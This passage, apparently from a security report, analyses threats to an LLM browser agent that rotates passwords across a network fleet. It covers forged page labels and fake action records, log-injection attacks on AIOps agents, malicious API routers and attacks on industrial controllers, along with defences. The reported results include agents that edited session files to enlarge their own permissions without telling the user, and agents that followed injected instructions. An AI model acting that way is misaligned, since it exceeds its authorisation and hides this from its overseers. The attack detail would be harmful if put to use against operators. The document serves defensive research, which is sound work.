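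Forged element identifiers are most useful to the weakest attackers, who can put text on a device's pages but cannot otherwise change them. An attacker who controls a router's pages does not need forged identifiers, because they can rename the real buttons. An attacker who can only choose a laptop's hostname could try to make it look like a line in the agent's list of page elements, so that a click meant for the list of connected clients lands on a real switch elsewhere on the page. This is difficult because hostnames are short, though a log of attempted usernames may leave room for longer text.

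The researchers also forged records of an agent's earlier actions. Three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI) accepted a fake record of a code review they had never done, and approved malicious code as a result. A camera's page could similarly contain a fake record that the agent had already checked the router's settings. The attacker would need to know the format of such records, which the researchers sometimes had to trick the model into revealing.

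### Agents that manage networks from telemetry

Some agents decide what to change by reading telemetry, the logs, measurements and traces that a system produces about itself. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes telemetry as a channel that an adversary can write to. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, showed how an outsider can use it to make an agent damage the system it looks after. (AIOps is short for AI for IT operations.)

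An outsider with no login begins the attack by sending requests that are bound to fail, such as those for pages or users that don't exist. The application logs each failure along with some of the request's text, which contains a false explanation for the errors and a harmful remedy that seems to follow from it. The failures also trigger an alert, which prompts the agent to investigate. The agent reads the logs, accepts the explanation and proposes the remedy.

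Pasquini and colleagues tested the attack on a simulated social network, an online shop and a hotel booking system. They used two agent designs, each with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and three harmful remedies: installing software from the attacker's source, returning to a version with a known flaw, and weakening the configuration, for example by replacing HTTPS with HTTP in health checks. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, and the attack succeeded in 90% of the 180 trials. The more resistant agent design with GPT-4.1, the newer model, still proposed the attacker's remedy about 82% of the time.

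A trial counted as a success if another LLM judged that the agent's remedy matched the attacker's. The researchers checked 20 of these judgements by hand and found no errors. The 90% is therefore how often agents proposed harmful remedies, and a person reviewing them might stop some. However, the agents often made the false explanation more convincing by adding true details. In one run, the agent looked up the exact version of the web server and included it in its diagnosis.

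The researchers put ten standard prompt injections into the same logs, in what had been the easiest setting for the attacker, and none succeeded. The agent recognised the text as malicious in just over half of the trials. As in the tests by Choi and colleagues, the models resisted commands much better than false facts.

A compromised device gives the attacker more control over telemetry than these outsiders had. Suppose a compromised switch reports heavy packet loss on the connection between two healthy neighbours. The attacker could not reroute the neighbours' traffic from the switch alone, but an agent trying to restore service might send it through the compromised switch, where the attacker can read it.

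The researchers' defence, AIOpsShield, would not help much here. It replaces the parts of each log entry that outsiders can influence with placeholders such as "User#12". When the researchers repeated their attacks with this defence in place, none succeeded. But it relies on the application to write the rest of each entry accurately, and a compromised switch can forge the entire entry, including measurements that contain no text from outsiders.

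Few studies test agents as they change configurations, which is when this kind of deception does its damage. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 185 sources on LLMs in network and IT operations. It found fairly strong evidence for agents that retrieve information or diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations.

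### Permission to use a tool and permission to make a change

Even after a page or log has misled the model, the software that carries out its actions can still block them. Mellafe Zuvic distinguishes two permission checks that this software might make. Capability gating determines which tools the agent has, such as a tool for changing a payout account. Per-call authorisation determines whether the agent may use that tool now, with this value and on this target. Checking the value's format is no substitute for per-call authorisation, because an attacker's account number has the same format as a customer's.

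Mellafe Zuvic examined the public source code of three products: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for agents that handle payments. All three let developers restrict the agent's tools, but by default none checked the values in each call against a policy before carrying it out. Developers can add approval steps, and Stripe's restricted keys limit what an agent can do, but within those limits the toolkit passes on whatever amount or customer the model supplies.

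A demonstration with a mock shop used a fixed tool call, in place of a deceived model's output, to change the shop's payout account to the attacker's. LangChain carried out the call because the agent had permission to use the tool. Mellafe Zuvic's control, ScopeGate, refused the same call because the account was not on the operator's list. ScopeGate also refused 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that was given the reason for each refusal. It allowed all ten legitimate calls. An earlier version accepted a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value that passed the check against the spending limit.

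The operator's list of allowed settings has to come from a source the model can't influence. If the agent reads a compromised camera's page to find out which DNS servers it may use, the attacker can decide which servers are allowed.

Browser agents make the problem worse because their tools are general. An agent that is allowed to click can press every button it can reach. Foerster and colleagues point out that a policy has nothing to check in the click itself, because the click's effect depends entirely on the page. A policy can check more in the request the browser then sends, which usually contains an address, a field and a value.

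COBRA, the defence that Zingrillo and colleagues propose, uses a planning model to record, before the agent sees any page, which destinations and values each branch of the plan may use. A proxy then compares every outgoing request with that record. COBRA stopped all the attacks in the researchers' benchmark and completed 97% of the ordinary tasks. One group of attacks changed only a value, and another changed only the destination. When the researchers turned off the check for either kind of change, at least 55% of the attacks in that group succeeded.

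### Disabling remote access on one router

Suppose the operator asks the agent to disable remote access on router 12. An attacker has altered the router's web pages but not the program that stores its settings. Remote access and the firewall are both on, but the attacker has labelled the firewall's switch "Remote access".

The agent logs in, finds the switch labelled "Remote access", turns it off and saves the change. But the browser instead sends router 12 a request to turn off the firewall. The agent reports that it has finished, though remote access is still on and the firewall is now off.

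A check on the outgoing request would have caught this. Before the agent opened the page, software outside the model would have recorded that the only permitted change was to set remote access to "off" on router 12. The request had the right device and value but the wrong field, so the software would have blocked it. Requests caused by other false descriptions would fail because the device or value was wrong.

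| False description on the page | Request that leaves the browser | Device | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall switch labelled "Remote access" | Router 12, firewall, off | Right | Wrong | Right |
| "On" and "off" reversed | Router 12, remote access, on | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Settings link that opens router 21 | Router 21, remote access, off | Wrong | Right | Right |
| New DNS server filled in on the same form | Router 12, remote access, off, plus a DNS change | Right | One field too many | Right for the requested field |
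| "Remote access is already off" | None | Nothing to check | Nothing to check | Nothing to check |

A rule that only limits the agent to clicking and typing would allow the action in every row of the table. A list of approved addresses would catch only the link to router 21, and would miss even that if the list covered the whole fleet. COBRA has the same weakness without a description of the site's operations, because it then checks only which host a request goes to.

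The check also requires knowing which field controls remote access. Device forms often use obscure field names, so someone has to work out their meaning from the manufacturer's documentation or an uncompromised router of the same model. If the software took the names from router 12's own pages, the attacker could swap them along with the labels.

The last row is the hardest to catch, because the agent sends no request. Zingrillo and colleagues acknowledge that checking requests can't establish whether a condition the agent read on the screen is true. The software could treat the missing request as a sign that the task is unfinished and send the change anyway. That would work on this router because the program that stores its settings is still genuine. If the attacker also controlled the firmware, the router could accept the correct request and leave remote access on. *NetConfArena* (2026),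 a benchmark for agents that configure networks, judges a configuration by how the network behaves afterwards rather than by whether a device accepted the commands. For router 12, that means trying to open its management page from outside the network.

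## Disruption of the administrative task and of the physical process

A compromised device can harm the operator even if the attacker gets no new passwords and changes no settings elsewhere. It can keep the agent from finishing its work or lead the agent to record the wrong result. If the device is an industrial controller, the harm can extend to the pumps, valves and motors it runs.

### Endless loops

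Browser agents often get stuck even when no one is attacking them. *BrowserForge* (2026) examined 100 runs of a small browser agent on ordinary websites and found that 71 ended with the agent repeating actions without making progress. In 29 of those, the agent clicked the same spot at least four times although the page didn't change. In the others, it kept going back or scrolling. Larger models probably get stuck less often, but an attacker who controls a camera can deliberately create the same conditions, with a "Save" button that does nothing or a session that expires just before each save.

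An attacker can also disrupt the task with injected text. *Mind the Web* includes one attack that traps an agent in an endless loop and another that convinces it that its task is finished or must stop. The paper reports success rates of 80% to 100% across its nine attack types, though the agents date from 2025.

The two agents compared in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) halt if they repeat an action more than three times on the same observation or produce three invalid actions in a row. An attacker can get around the repetition rule by putting a running clock on the page, so that no two observations match. A limit on total steps or minutes doesn't depend on what the page displays, but the rotation still fails if the agent reaches that limit.

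If the agent handles devices one after another, a stall on the camera delays every device after it. At the average speed in Mosciatti's test, an agent that loses an hour on the camera could have done about 23 other rotations in that time.

### Cost exhaustion

Each extra step also costs money, because the model has to process the page again. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) tested malicious tool servers that drew agents into long exchanges but still let them reach the correct answer. This multiplied the cost of a query by up to 658. At that maximum, rotating the camera's password would cost about USD 72 instead of USD 0.11, and the quarterly bill for all 200 devices would be about USD 94 instead of USD 22. The paper measured the maximum in an emulator, with tool responses rather than web pages. For an operator with one compromised camera, lost time is probably the bigger problem.

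An attacker can also make the agent do more computation without adding steps. *Clawdrain* (2026) describes an earlier attack called OverThink, which plants decoy problems in content the model retrieves so that the model spends hidden reasoning on them.

A fixed budget limits all of these attacks. In the system that Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) propose in *Bounded Autonomy*, software outside the model calculates the most that each model call could use and reserves that amount beforehand. If H is the limit for the whole run, S the amount already spent and P the amount reserved for calls in progress, a new call that could use up to q may go ahead only if

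S + P + q ≤ H

Each subtask has its own budget, which is based on normal runs and is not renewed on a retry. After an interruption, a subtask can use only a recovery budget that is shared by all subtasks and is never refilled.

Each device in the fleet should be a separate subtask, or the camera could use up the budget for the others. If the operator allows each device five times the average cost, the camera can waste at most USD 0.55 before recovery begins. The shared recovery fund is more vulnerable. If ten uncompromised devices fail for ordinary reasons, they will need the same fund, and a camera early in the list could exhaust it before the agent reaches them.

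### Forced lockouts

Many devices block an account or a network address after several failed logins. Anyone who can reach the device's login page can lock the agent out by entering wrong passwords, without having to deceive the model. A compromised camera can also reject the correct password until the agent stops trying.

Locking the agent out of the camera gains the attacker little, since the compromised firmware can refuse logins at any time. The harm is greater if the whole fleet checks logins against one central account, because repeated failed logins on the camera could lock that account on every device. But the camera receives the account's name at the first login and may be able to send the failed logins itself, so the attacker may gain little from using the agent in this case too.

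### What the vault records and what the device accepts

A password rotation has to update both the vault and the device. If only one changes, the operator may lose access or the old password may stay in use.

| Vault records | Device accepts only the old password | Device accepts only the new password | Device accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old password | Nothing has changed, so the agent can try again | False failure: the operator can't log in | The operator can log in, but the new password also works |
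| New password | False success: the old password works, but the operator can't log in | The rotation succeeded | False success: the operator can log in, but the old password also works |

In a false failure, the device saves the new password but displays an error. The agent reports that the change failed, so the vault keeps the old password and discards the new one. The operator can no longer log in, and the attacker may be the only person with the working password. The same problem can occur on an uncompromised device if the connection drops after the device saves the password but before the confirmation arrives.

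In a false success, the page confirms a change that never happened. If the operator was rotating passwords because of a leak, anyone with the leaked password can still log in, even though the operator's records show that it was replaced.

An attacker with full firmware control doesn't need the old password to stay on the device. Faking a successful password change is more useful to an attacker who relies on a stolen password and can only intercept unencrypted traffic. This attacker can block the agent's change request and forge the confirmation. When the agent checks the change by logging in with the new password, the attacker replaces it with the old one in transit. The device is working correctly and accepts the old password because it is still valid, so the agent's check passes.

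### Keeping both passwords

The vault can prevent many lockouts by saving the new password as pending before the agent submits it, and by keeping the old one until the outcome is known. If the agent crashes or the page displays an error, one of the two should still work. Chen and colleagues apply a similar rule to any action with an unknown outcome. Their system checks the state through a trusted source before it allows a retry, and blocks the retry if it can't determine what happened.

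An agent that retries a password change should reuse the same pending password. If it generates a new one each time, then after three attempts the device might accept the original password or any of the three new ones. Finding the right one could take three failed logins, which is enough to trigger a lockout on some devices.

When an agent changes a device's password, an altered web page can submit a password of the attacker's choice instead of the agent's. Even if the vault keeps both the old and new passwords, neither will work, and the operator will need another administrator account or a factory reset.

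On an uncompromised device with a secure connection, the agent can determine whether a password change took effect by trying both passwords, because only one should work. Compromised firmware can accept only the new password from the agent while still accepting the old one from the attacker's address, so another login through the same interface can't confirm the change.

Chen and colleagues avoid this problem in their proposed system by assuming that the application reports its true state through an interface the attacker can't alter. A compromised camera has no such interface. A password is also harder to verify independently than a firewall rule, because the device itself controls which passwords it accepts. If the operator suspects a compromise, the vault should keep both the old and new passwords and mark the rotation as unsettled until someone has restored or replaced the device.

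### From a settings page to a motor

Industrial equipment has several layers between a settings page and the physical process. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (Rodda and Mavroudis, 2025) describes the standard arrangement. Sensors measure the process, and actuators such as valves change it. A programmable logic controller (PLC) reads the sensors and commands the actuators. An operator panel displays the readings and lets a person send commands to the controller. Someone with access to the panel can therefore affect the process without direct access to the controller.

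*Compromising Industrial Processes using Web-Based Programmable Logic Controller Malware* (Pickren, Shekari and colleagues, 2024) uses a testbed in which an operator enters a motor speed on a web page. The controller converts the number into a signal between 0 and 10 volts, and a motor drive adjusts the speed to match. A sensor reports the actual speed to the controller. If an agent enters the wrong number, the motor speeds up or slows down without anyone having to approve the change.

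Pickren and colleagues also explain that the web pages of a home router or printer are mostly for setup, while those of a controller are often used for continuous monitoring and control. An agent that logs in to a controller only to change its password may therefore also have access to the process controls.

### Restarts, timing and availability

Restarting an office router interrupts work for a few minutes. According to Liebl, Lathrop and colleagues (2024) in *Threat Analysis of Industrial Internet of Things Devices*, availability matters most to factory operators because a single temporary breakdown can stop production. An attacker can disable a device by changing its configuration, or report false temperatures that lead operators to make an emergency stop.

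An ordinary administrative step can also cause an outage. If a page displays the notice "Restart required to apply the new password", an agent that complies might restart a controller that is filling a tank. As with configuration changes, the agent increases the risk mainly when the attacker can only alter the page, or when a compromised camera's page leads the agent to restart a separate controller.

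Timing also matters, because many controllers must respond within strict time limits. Rodda and Mavroudis suggest that operators may leave controllers unpatched for years partly because updates require downtime. An operator may have to wait for planned maintenance before letting an agent do anything that could require a restart.

Manual operation is a limited fallback. In a SANS Institute survey cited in The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026), only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours.

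Leaving passwords unchanged is also dangerous. Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, reports cyberattacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the affected devices had default passwords or none. These systems need better passwords, but a password change falsely reported as failed could leave their operators unable to adjust a pump.

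### Malware in a controller's own web pages

Pickren and colleagues showed on their testbed that an attacker can disrupt a physical process through a controller's web pages alone. Their malware is a script stored in those pages. It runs in the browser of whoever opens them and uses that person's login to operate the controller's normal functions. The attacker doesn't have to change the control program or the rest of the firmware.

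In the test, the script set the motor to its highest speed while the operator panels displayed normal readings recorded the day before. An emergency light came on about 7.4 seconds after the attack began. The researchers had set the safety threshold low enough to avoid real damage. At Mosciatti's average, a password rotation takes about 20 times that long, so neither the agent's final check nor the morning report would come in time.

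The researchers also found ways to put malicious scripts on controllers from six major manufacturers, which together have more than 80% of the world market. Some methods used flaws that manufacturers have since fixed, while others needed a password or physical access. On some controllers, a script can then overwrite individual values, and on one it can replace the whole project through the "Restore from Backup" function. Scripts can also remain in the browsers of panels and workstations and infect a replacement controller.

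A browser agent that opens an infected page runs the script too. If operator panels already display the page all day, the agent may give the attacker only higher privileges, because a panel may have a restricted account, while an agent that changes passwords probably logs in as an administrator.

### PLCBench: from access to physical effect

An unauthorised write to a controller doesn't always disrupt the physical process, because the control program may overwrite the value moments later or a safety limit may counteract it. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2026) measured how often LLM agents could turn network access into a lasting physical effect. The benchmark used four real controllers, from Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi, connected to simulated tanks and heaters. Each agent received the controller's address, a description of the process and a harmful objective, and had to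 work out the controller's protocol and which values to change.

Five models each ran three times on all 16 combinations of controller and process, for a total of 240 runs. Agents changed a value relevant to the process in 137 runs, but held it in the harmful state for the required 30 seconds in only 75. The success rate after such a change varied by process.

| Harmful objective | Runs with a relevant write | Runs that held the harmful state for 30 seconds |
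|---|---|---|
| One tank more than 85% full | 34 | 25 |
| Temperature above 130°C | 36 | 20 |
| Tank more than 85% full and above 60°C | 34 | 19 |
| One tank above 85% and another between 45% and 60% | 33 | 11 |

The safety limits still allowed some dangerous conditions. In the single-tank process, the harmful range began at 85%, but the controller didn't force the level down until 90%. The objective involving two tank levels was harder to achieve because changing one also affected the other.

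The strongest model, GPT 5.5, was much more likely than the others to turn access into a physical effect. It reached the harmful state in 38 of the 40 runs in which it made a relevant write, compared with 37 of 97 for the other four models combined. In a separate comparison on two controllers and three processes, more detailed process data raised the success rate after a relevant write from 44.2% to 64.0%. Operators therefore shouldn't rely on the difficulty of disrupting the process for protection, especially against newer models.

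In 98 of the 240 runs, agents failed to read any valid data from the controller, mostly because they struggled with its protocol. A web management interface would remove much of this difficulty, since its controls have labels written for people.

The agents in PLCBench were attackers with a harmful objective. Their results help bound the physical consequences of access to a controller, but don't measure how often a false page would make an administrator's agent cause harm. A deceived agent might make one wrong change and leave, while the PLCBench agents could watch the process and adjust their attack. PLCBench also didn't test damage to equipment or the response of human operators.

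More recent tests of attacking agents had higher success rates. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios in an isolated laboratory run by the consultancy Booz Allen. They reached the industrial control network from the edge of the network in just over 16 minutes.

### Government guidance

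The most relevant official guidance is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which CISA and eight partner agencies published in December 2025. The agencies write that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" and list prompt injection among the risks. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to have a way to return to conventional automation or manual control if the AI fails.

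Changing a password isn't a safety decision, so the guidance doesn't rule out an agent that only rotates passwords. But if the agent's account can also change motor speeds or restart the controller, a deceptive page could turn a routine password change into a safety problem. An account that can change passwords but not process settings would reduce this risk, although many devices may not offer one.

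CISA and its partners also recommend logging the AI's actions under an identity separate from any human user's. This would help an investigator tell an agent's mistaken change from an administrator's deliberate one. CISA (2026) and several of the same partners later published broader guidance on AI agents, which covers risks including privilege escalation and unclear accountability.

Human approval offers limited protection if the person sees only the false page that the agent sees. The 2025 guidance recommends training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as separate temperature sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. In the motor test, the panels displayed normal readings, but a separate speed sensor would have revealed the attack.

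## Which components the threat model trusts, and what follows if one fails

The list of trusted components for the quarterly password rotation initially included only the vault, the browser, the code that runs the agent's loop, the LLM and the operator's instructions. The rotation also depends on the company that runs the model, the connection to that company, the computer the agent runs on, the device inventory, the logs and anyone who approves changes. A conclusion such as "the compromised camera can't obtain the router's password" may depend on only some of these. If the threat model lists the components that each conclusion depends on, the operator knows which conclusions to recheck when a component fails.

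### How SecureClaw states its dependencies

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes a design for an agent that reads private data and takes actions such as sending e-mail. The runtime contains the model and plans the work. A gateway fetches sensitive data, puts it in a separate store, and gives the runtime only a reference number and a short summary. When the runtime proposes an action, a policy engine approves or rejects that exact request. Only the executor can carry out actions, and it checks the approval against the request before acting.

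Ma and Schmid then list what an attacker gains by controlling each part.

| Part the attacker controls | What fails |
|---|---|
| Runtime, including the model | Neither main guarantee, though the attacker sees the summaries and can take any action the policy allows |
| Gateway | Secrecy of the data, and possibly the meaning of the requests that the policy engine checks |
| Data store | Secrecy of the data, and possibly the link between a reference number and its contents |
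| Policy engine | Control over actions, because it can approve forbidden requests |
| Executor | All control over actions, and the secrecy of data it needs to carry them out |

SecureClaw is designed on the assumption that the runtime is hostile, so an attacker gains least by taking over the model. On Agent Security Bench, attacks on an agent running GPT-5.6-Luna succeeded in 64.6% of cases without protection and in none of 2,000 cases with SecureClaw.

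Ma and Schmid also prove a bound on the chance that the executor carries out a request nobody approved:

Pr[unapproved action] ≤ Pr[forged approval] + Pr[two requests share a fingerprint]

With standard cryptography, both terms on the right are tiny. But the proof assumes that every action goes through the executor and that identical requests have identical effects. A compromised router breaks the second assumption, because its firmware determines what a request does. SecureClaw could therefore ensure that only the approved request went to router 12, but it could not ensure that the router switched off remote access.

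### The components behind a password rotation

A similar table for the fleet of 200 devices has more rows.

| Component | Why the operator trusts it | Evidence on that trust | Conclusion that fails with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator and task description | They define what is authorised | Software can enforce a mistaken instruction perfectly | Every authorised change is a wanted one |
| Device inventory | It links each address to a device and a password | Small labelling errors caused leaks in tests | Each password goes to the right device |
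| Model | It usually follows the operator | Resistance to attack varies by model and release | The agent will refuse harmful steps |
| Model provider | It has a contract and a reputation to protect | Outsiders can't easily detect a poisoned model | The model behaves as it did in testing |
| Path to the provider | Encryption protects each connection | Some intermediaries alter the model's replies | The agent acts on what the model chose |
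| Agent code | Developers can inspect and test it | All four agents in one study failed several attacks | Limits outside the model will hold |
| Browser and extensions | Browsers keep sites apart | Agents can carry data between sites | The camera's page can't reach the router's |
| Host computer | The operator manages it | Its administrator can normally read the agent's memory | Nearly all of them |
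| Credential vault | It releases passwords under fixed rules | An agent's token may open every entry | A takeover exposes only one device |
| Device's network identity | A certificate or address identifies it | Compromised firmware keeps the same identity | The password reaches the intended device |
| Logs | The device doesn't write them | Attackers altered the logs of three agents out of four | Investigators can establish what happened |
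| Human approver | A person may notice what the agent missed | People tire and may see only the false page | Risky changes get a separate check |

These components can fail together. If the vault, the browser and the logs are all on the agent's host, an attacker who controls the host controls all three. An attacker who can rewrite the provider's replies in transit to the agent can choose the agent's actions, as if they had taken over the model.

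Other protections rely on the inventory, though it gets little attention. If it lists the camera's address and certificate under the router's name, a credential tool will pass all its checks and send the router's password to the camera. Ma and Schmid tested a comparable mistake by making their gateway miss some of the data fields it should have protected. When it missed about 1% of the fields, protected data leaked in 3.6% of the attacked scenarios. When it missed 20%, data leaked in 17.1%. The fields were in simulated office records, so these rates don't carry over to a device list, but the test does show that errors in human-supplied labels cause failures in the code that enforces them.

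### Whether to trust the model

Many agents, including the credential manager in *From Monoliths to Swarms*, depend on the model to follow its instructions. Several recent security designs instead assume that the model will sometimes do what an attacker wants.

In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) places a "reasoning plane" inside the trust boundary. This plane is policy software, not the LLM. It evaluates each proposed action based on who delegated the authority, the agent's plan, the session state and the plane's earlier decisions. Four other planes (network, identity, endpoint and data) then enforce the result. Tallam assumes that attackers may control the content an agent reads and the output of its tools, which would include a compromised camera's web page.

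In Tallam's design, delegation can only reduce authority. If K₁ to Kₙ are the permissions held at each step from the operator to the agent, the agent's effective permissions are

K = K₁ ∩ K₂ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

If the operator is allowed to administer all 200 devices but delegates only camera 17, the agent can administer only that camera, whatever the model outputs. This limit depends on the policy software, and Tallam calls a compromise of that software catastrophic.

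In *The Stochastic Deputy*, Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) go further and give their hypothetical attacker "complete control of the agent's behaviour". They argue that an LLM agent has more authority than any one request needs, uses that authority unpredictably, and receives instructions and data through the same channel. Testing can estimate how often such an agent fails but can't show that it never will. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) reach the same position by comparing the LLM to a computer user. They argue that an agent's software should stay secure even if someone manipulates the model, just as an operating system should stay secure even if a user falls for a phishing message.

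All three designs therefore leave the LLM outside the trusted set. They conflict with products and prompts that rely on the model to refuse.

Baig and colleagues tested that reliance on a hotel management system. The agent's login gave access to three hotels, but its task concerned only one. In one version, the agent's tool accepted a hotel number and checked it against the login's permissions. When the user gave a plausible reason to fetch another hotel's figures, the agent did so in 26 of 41 trials. Claude Opus 5 complied in all 18 of its trials, while three versions of GPT-5.6 declined in all 15 of theirs. The software served every request because the login covered all three hotels.

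The results differed when the attacker hid an instruction in a guest's note, which is closer to text on a device page. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and the older GPT-5.4-mini never followed it, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did in 9 of 18 trials. When the attacker presented the instruction as a system directive in the user's message, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini followed it in all 36 of their trials, while Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 never followed it. An operator may therefore change the risk considerably by changing only the model.

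These results also give some support for trusting a good model. Adding an instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data reduced the leaks to zero in 33 trials with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. That is a large improvement for one sentence in a prompt, although the researchers' 95% confidence interval for the leak rate still extended to 10%. Anthropic's recent browser tests also support this. A capable model can also judge unusual cases that nobody thought to include in a policy.

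Distrusting the model can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Ma and Schmid tested CaMeL, a defence that strictly limits how untrusted data can affect an agent's actions. It stopped all 629 attacks in one benchmark but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 68 for an unprotected agent. SecureClaw let four attacks through and completed 59 tasks. Someone also has to write the policy, and Tallam warns that organisations consistently underestimate this work. Computing time matters less. Tallam's policy software took about 5 to 15 microseconds per decision. For Baig and colleagues, opening a fresh database connection added about 0.6 seconds to each request, while a password rotation takes over two minutes.

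For the fleet, the model's measured resistance helps to estimate how often an attack will succeed, but the worst case depends on what the agent can reach. Let E be the set of devices that the agent can administer in one session and C the set that the attacker already controls. If the attacker takes over the model completely, the additional devices within reach are

G = E \ C

An attacker who has compromised one camera can gain access to 199 other devices through an agent that has logins for all 200. If the agent can reach only that camera, the attacker gains no other devices through it, whatever the model does. The operator can therefore rule out this spread without trusting the model.

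The formula assumes that the agent can't enlarge E, but some of the agents tested by Baig and colleagues did. In another version of the hotel test, the tool read the hotel number from a session file instead of accepting it from the agent. No agent obtained another hotel's data by asking the tool for it. But in 12 of 56 trials, the agent used its command line to change the file or write a new one, and then called the tool again. Eleven of these trials involved Gemini and one involved GPT-5.4-mini, and none of the agents told the user. The real system uses a signed token, which an agent can't forge without the signing key. A browser agent that can edit files on its host could enlarge E in the same way if a plain text file determines which device it may administer.

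Even the strictest of these designs needs a competent model. Ma and Schmid don't claim that an allowed action is what the user wanted, and Tallam's design doesn't improve poor judgement. If an agent relies on a false line saying that remote access is already off, it can leave remote access on without exceeding its permissions.

### Agent code that has to do the enforcing

If the language model isn't trusted, the software around it has to enforce the limits. Pirch and colleagues tested whether four popular open-source agents could enforce them, using 16 attacks with up to three attempts at each. OpenClaw failed against all 16 and NemoClaw against 11. IronClaw and Nanobot each failed against seven, though some of the attacks didn't apply to them.

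Of the four agents, only OpenClaw let an attacker overwrite its source code or collect stored credentials. The others had some form of sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses a program can use. All four let one user extract another user's session data and would send messages to strangers. The researchers found that the agents mixed trusted and untrusted data in one context and enforced file permissions at the same privilege level as the code that processed input.

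The attacker in these tests sent messages to the agent or supplied a malicious add-on, and a compromised camera can do neither directly. The researchers also assumed the host was safe and excluded attacks on the agent's own web management interface. An operator can't exclude those attacks so easily, because anything on the management network, including the camera, may be able to open that interface.

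### The path to the model's provider

Many agents reach their model through an API router, a service that offers several providers' models at one address. (It is unrelated to the network routers in the fleet.) The connections on either side of the API router are encrypted, but the API router decrypts each request before sending it on to a provider and relaying the reply. *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, a 2026 paper on how to seal such services, explains that the complete exchange exists there as plain text while the request is in progress.

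Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, tested what happens when a router alters replies. They replayed recorded sessions to four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode) and inserted one malicious action in each run. Their methods ranged in subtlety from replacing the whole reply to generating a new one word by word, so that the explanation fitted the malicious action. Each test condition had 1,200 runs, one for each combination of 400 malicious actions and three programming tasks.

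None of the agents' built-in protections blocked any malicious actions. Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to be read-only, but only the prompt enforced that restriction, so an action inserted after the model had replied could still run. Some agents had an automatic reviewer, but its requests went through the same API router. The tests did not include modes in which a person approves each step, so the result applies to agents that work unattended, such as one that rotates passwords overnight.

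An additional check against a list of approved domains and software packages stopped 31% to 44% of the malicious actions. Separate LLM reviewers, which the researchers connected directly to their providers, stopped 39% to 64%, but 9% to 53% of the actions the reviewers blocked were legitimate. The attack also left few outward signs. With the crudest method, the share of programming tasks completed fell by 1 to 7 percentage points, depending on the model.

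Malicious API routers exist outside the laboratory. Fu and colleagues cite a survey of 428 routers in which nine (2%) inserted malicious actions and 18 (4%) misused credentials that passed through them. The survey is weak evidence about large commercial routers. Fu and colleagues also report that in March 2026 attackers published two credential-stealing versions of LiteLLM, a popular open-source API router. An operator who chose a reputable router could therefore still have installed a malicious update.

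An attacker who controls an intermediary between the agent and the model provider can change "click Save" to "add an administrator account" on any device the agent visits, and can read every password in the model's context, even if no camera is compromised. Connecting directly to the provider removes the intermediary, but the operator still has to trust the provider.

### The browser, its extensions and the host

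The browser's separation of sites protects the fleet less when one agent can read several sites. Trail of Bits, as well as Roesner and Kohlbrenner, found leaks, so a threat model that relies on the same-origin policy to keep the camera from accessing the router's pages needs evidence that the agent follows the policy too. Using a separate browser session for each device would make the threat model less dependent on the agent doing so.

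Users often give a browser extension permission to read and change every page they visit. A malicious extension with that permission can rename a button before the agent reads the page, or change a value just before the browser submits it. It can do this for all 200 devices without compromising any of them. It can also read a password once a credential tool has put it into a form, even if the tool hides the password from the model.

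If the agent sees a false label on a router's page, the router may be compromised, or a browser extension may have altered the page after it arrived. An operator could distinguish the two by loading the same page on another computer, unless a compromised router serves different pages to different visitors.

The host is harder to remove from the trusted set. Anyone with full control of it can normally read the agent's memory, replace its code and use its vault token. If the host is compromised, an operator should treat every credential the agent could reach as exposed.

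### Logs and human approval

Investigators need logs that an attacker can't change, but Pirch and colleagues altered the log files of three of the four agents they tested. Nanobot was the exception. Tallam's design links the records so that changes become visible. Each record contains a hash (a short fingerprint) of the one before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ)

Deleting a record from the middle breaks the hash chain, but deleting the last one leaves a shorter chain that still looks valid. When Tallam's test deleted one record at random, checking the chain detected 88.2% of the deletions. Saving a signed copy of the latest hash raised the detection rate to 100% in 2,000 trials. Without that copy, an attacker can avoid detection by deleting from the end, so the 88.2% rate overstates the protection.

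Even a complete log can list an action under the wrong agent. In the hotel tests, some agents used another trial's session file. The server identified callers by session file, so it recorded these agents' actions under the trial that owned the file. As a result, one Claude trial at first seemed to have obeyed an injection when another agent had made the request.

When a human must approve the agent's actions, Pirch and colleagues warn of approval fatigue, and Tallam expects people who receive many requests with little context to approve them automatically. If every rotation needs approval, someone has to review 200 requests a quarter, of which perhaps only one involves a compromised device. Even an attentive person may not catch a false claim from the camera if the approval message only repeats it.

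### What confidential computing protects

Confidential computing reduces how much the operator has to trust the host. It uses processor features to create a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area whose memory even the operating system and the cloud provider can't normally read. The TEE can also use remote attestation to give another computer cryptographic evidence of which code it is running. The vault could require this evidence before releasing a password.

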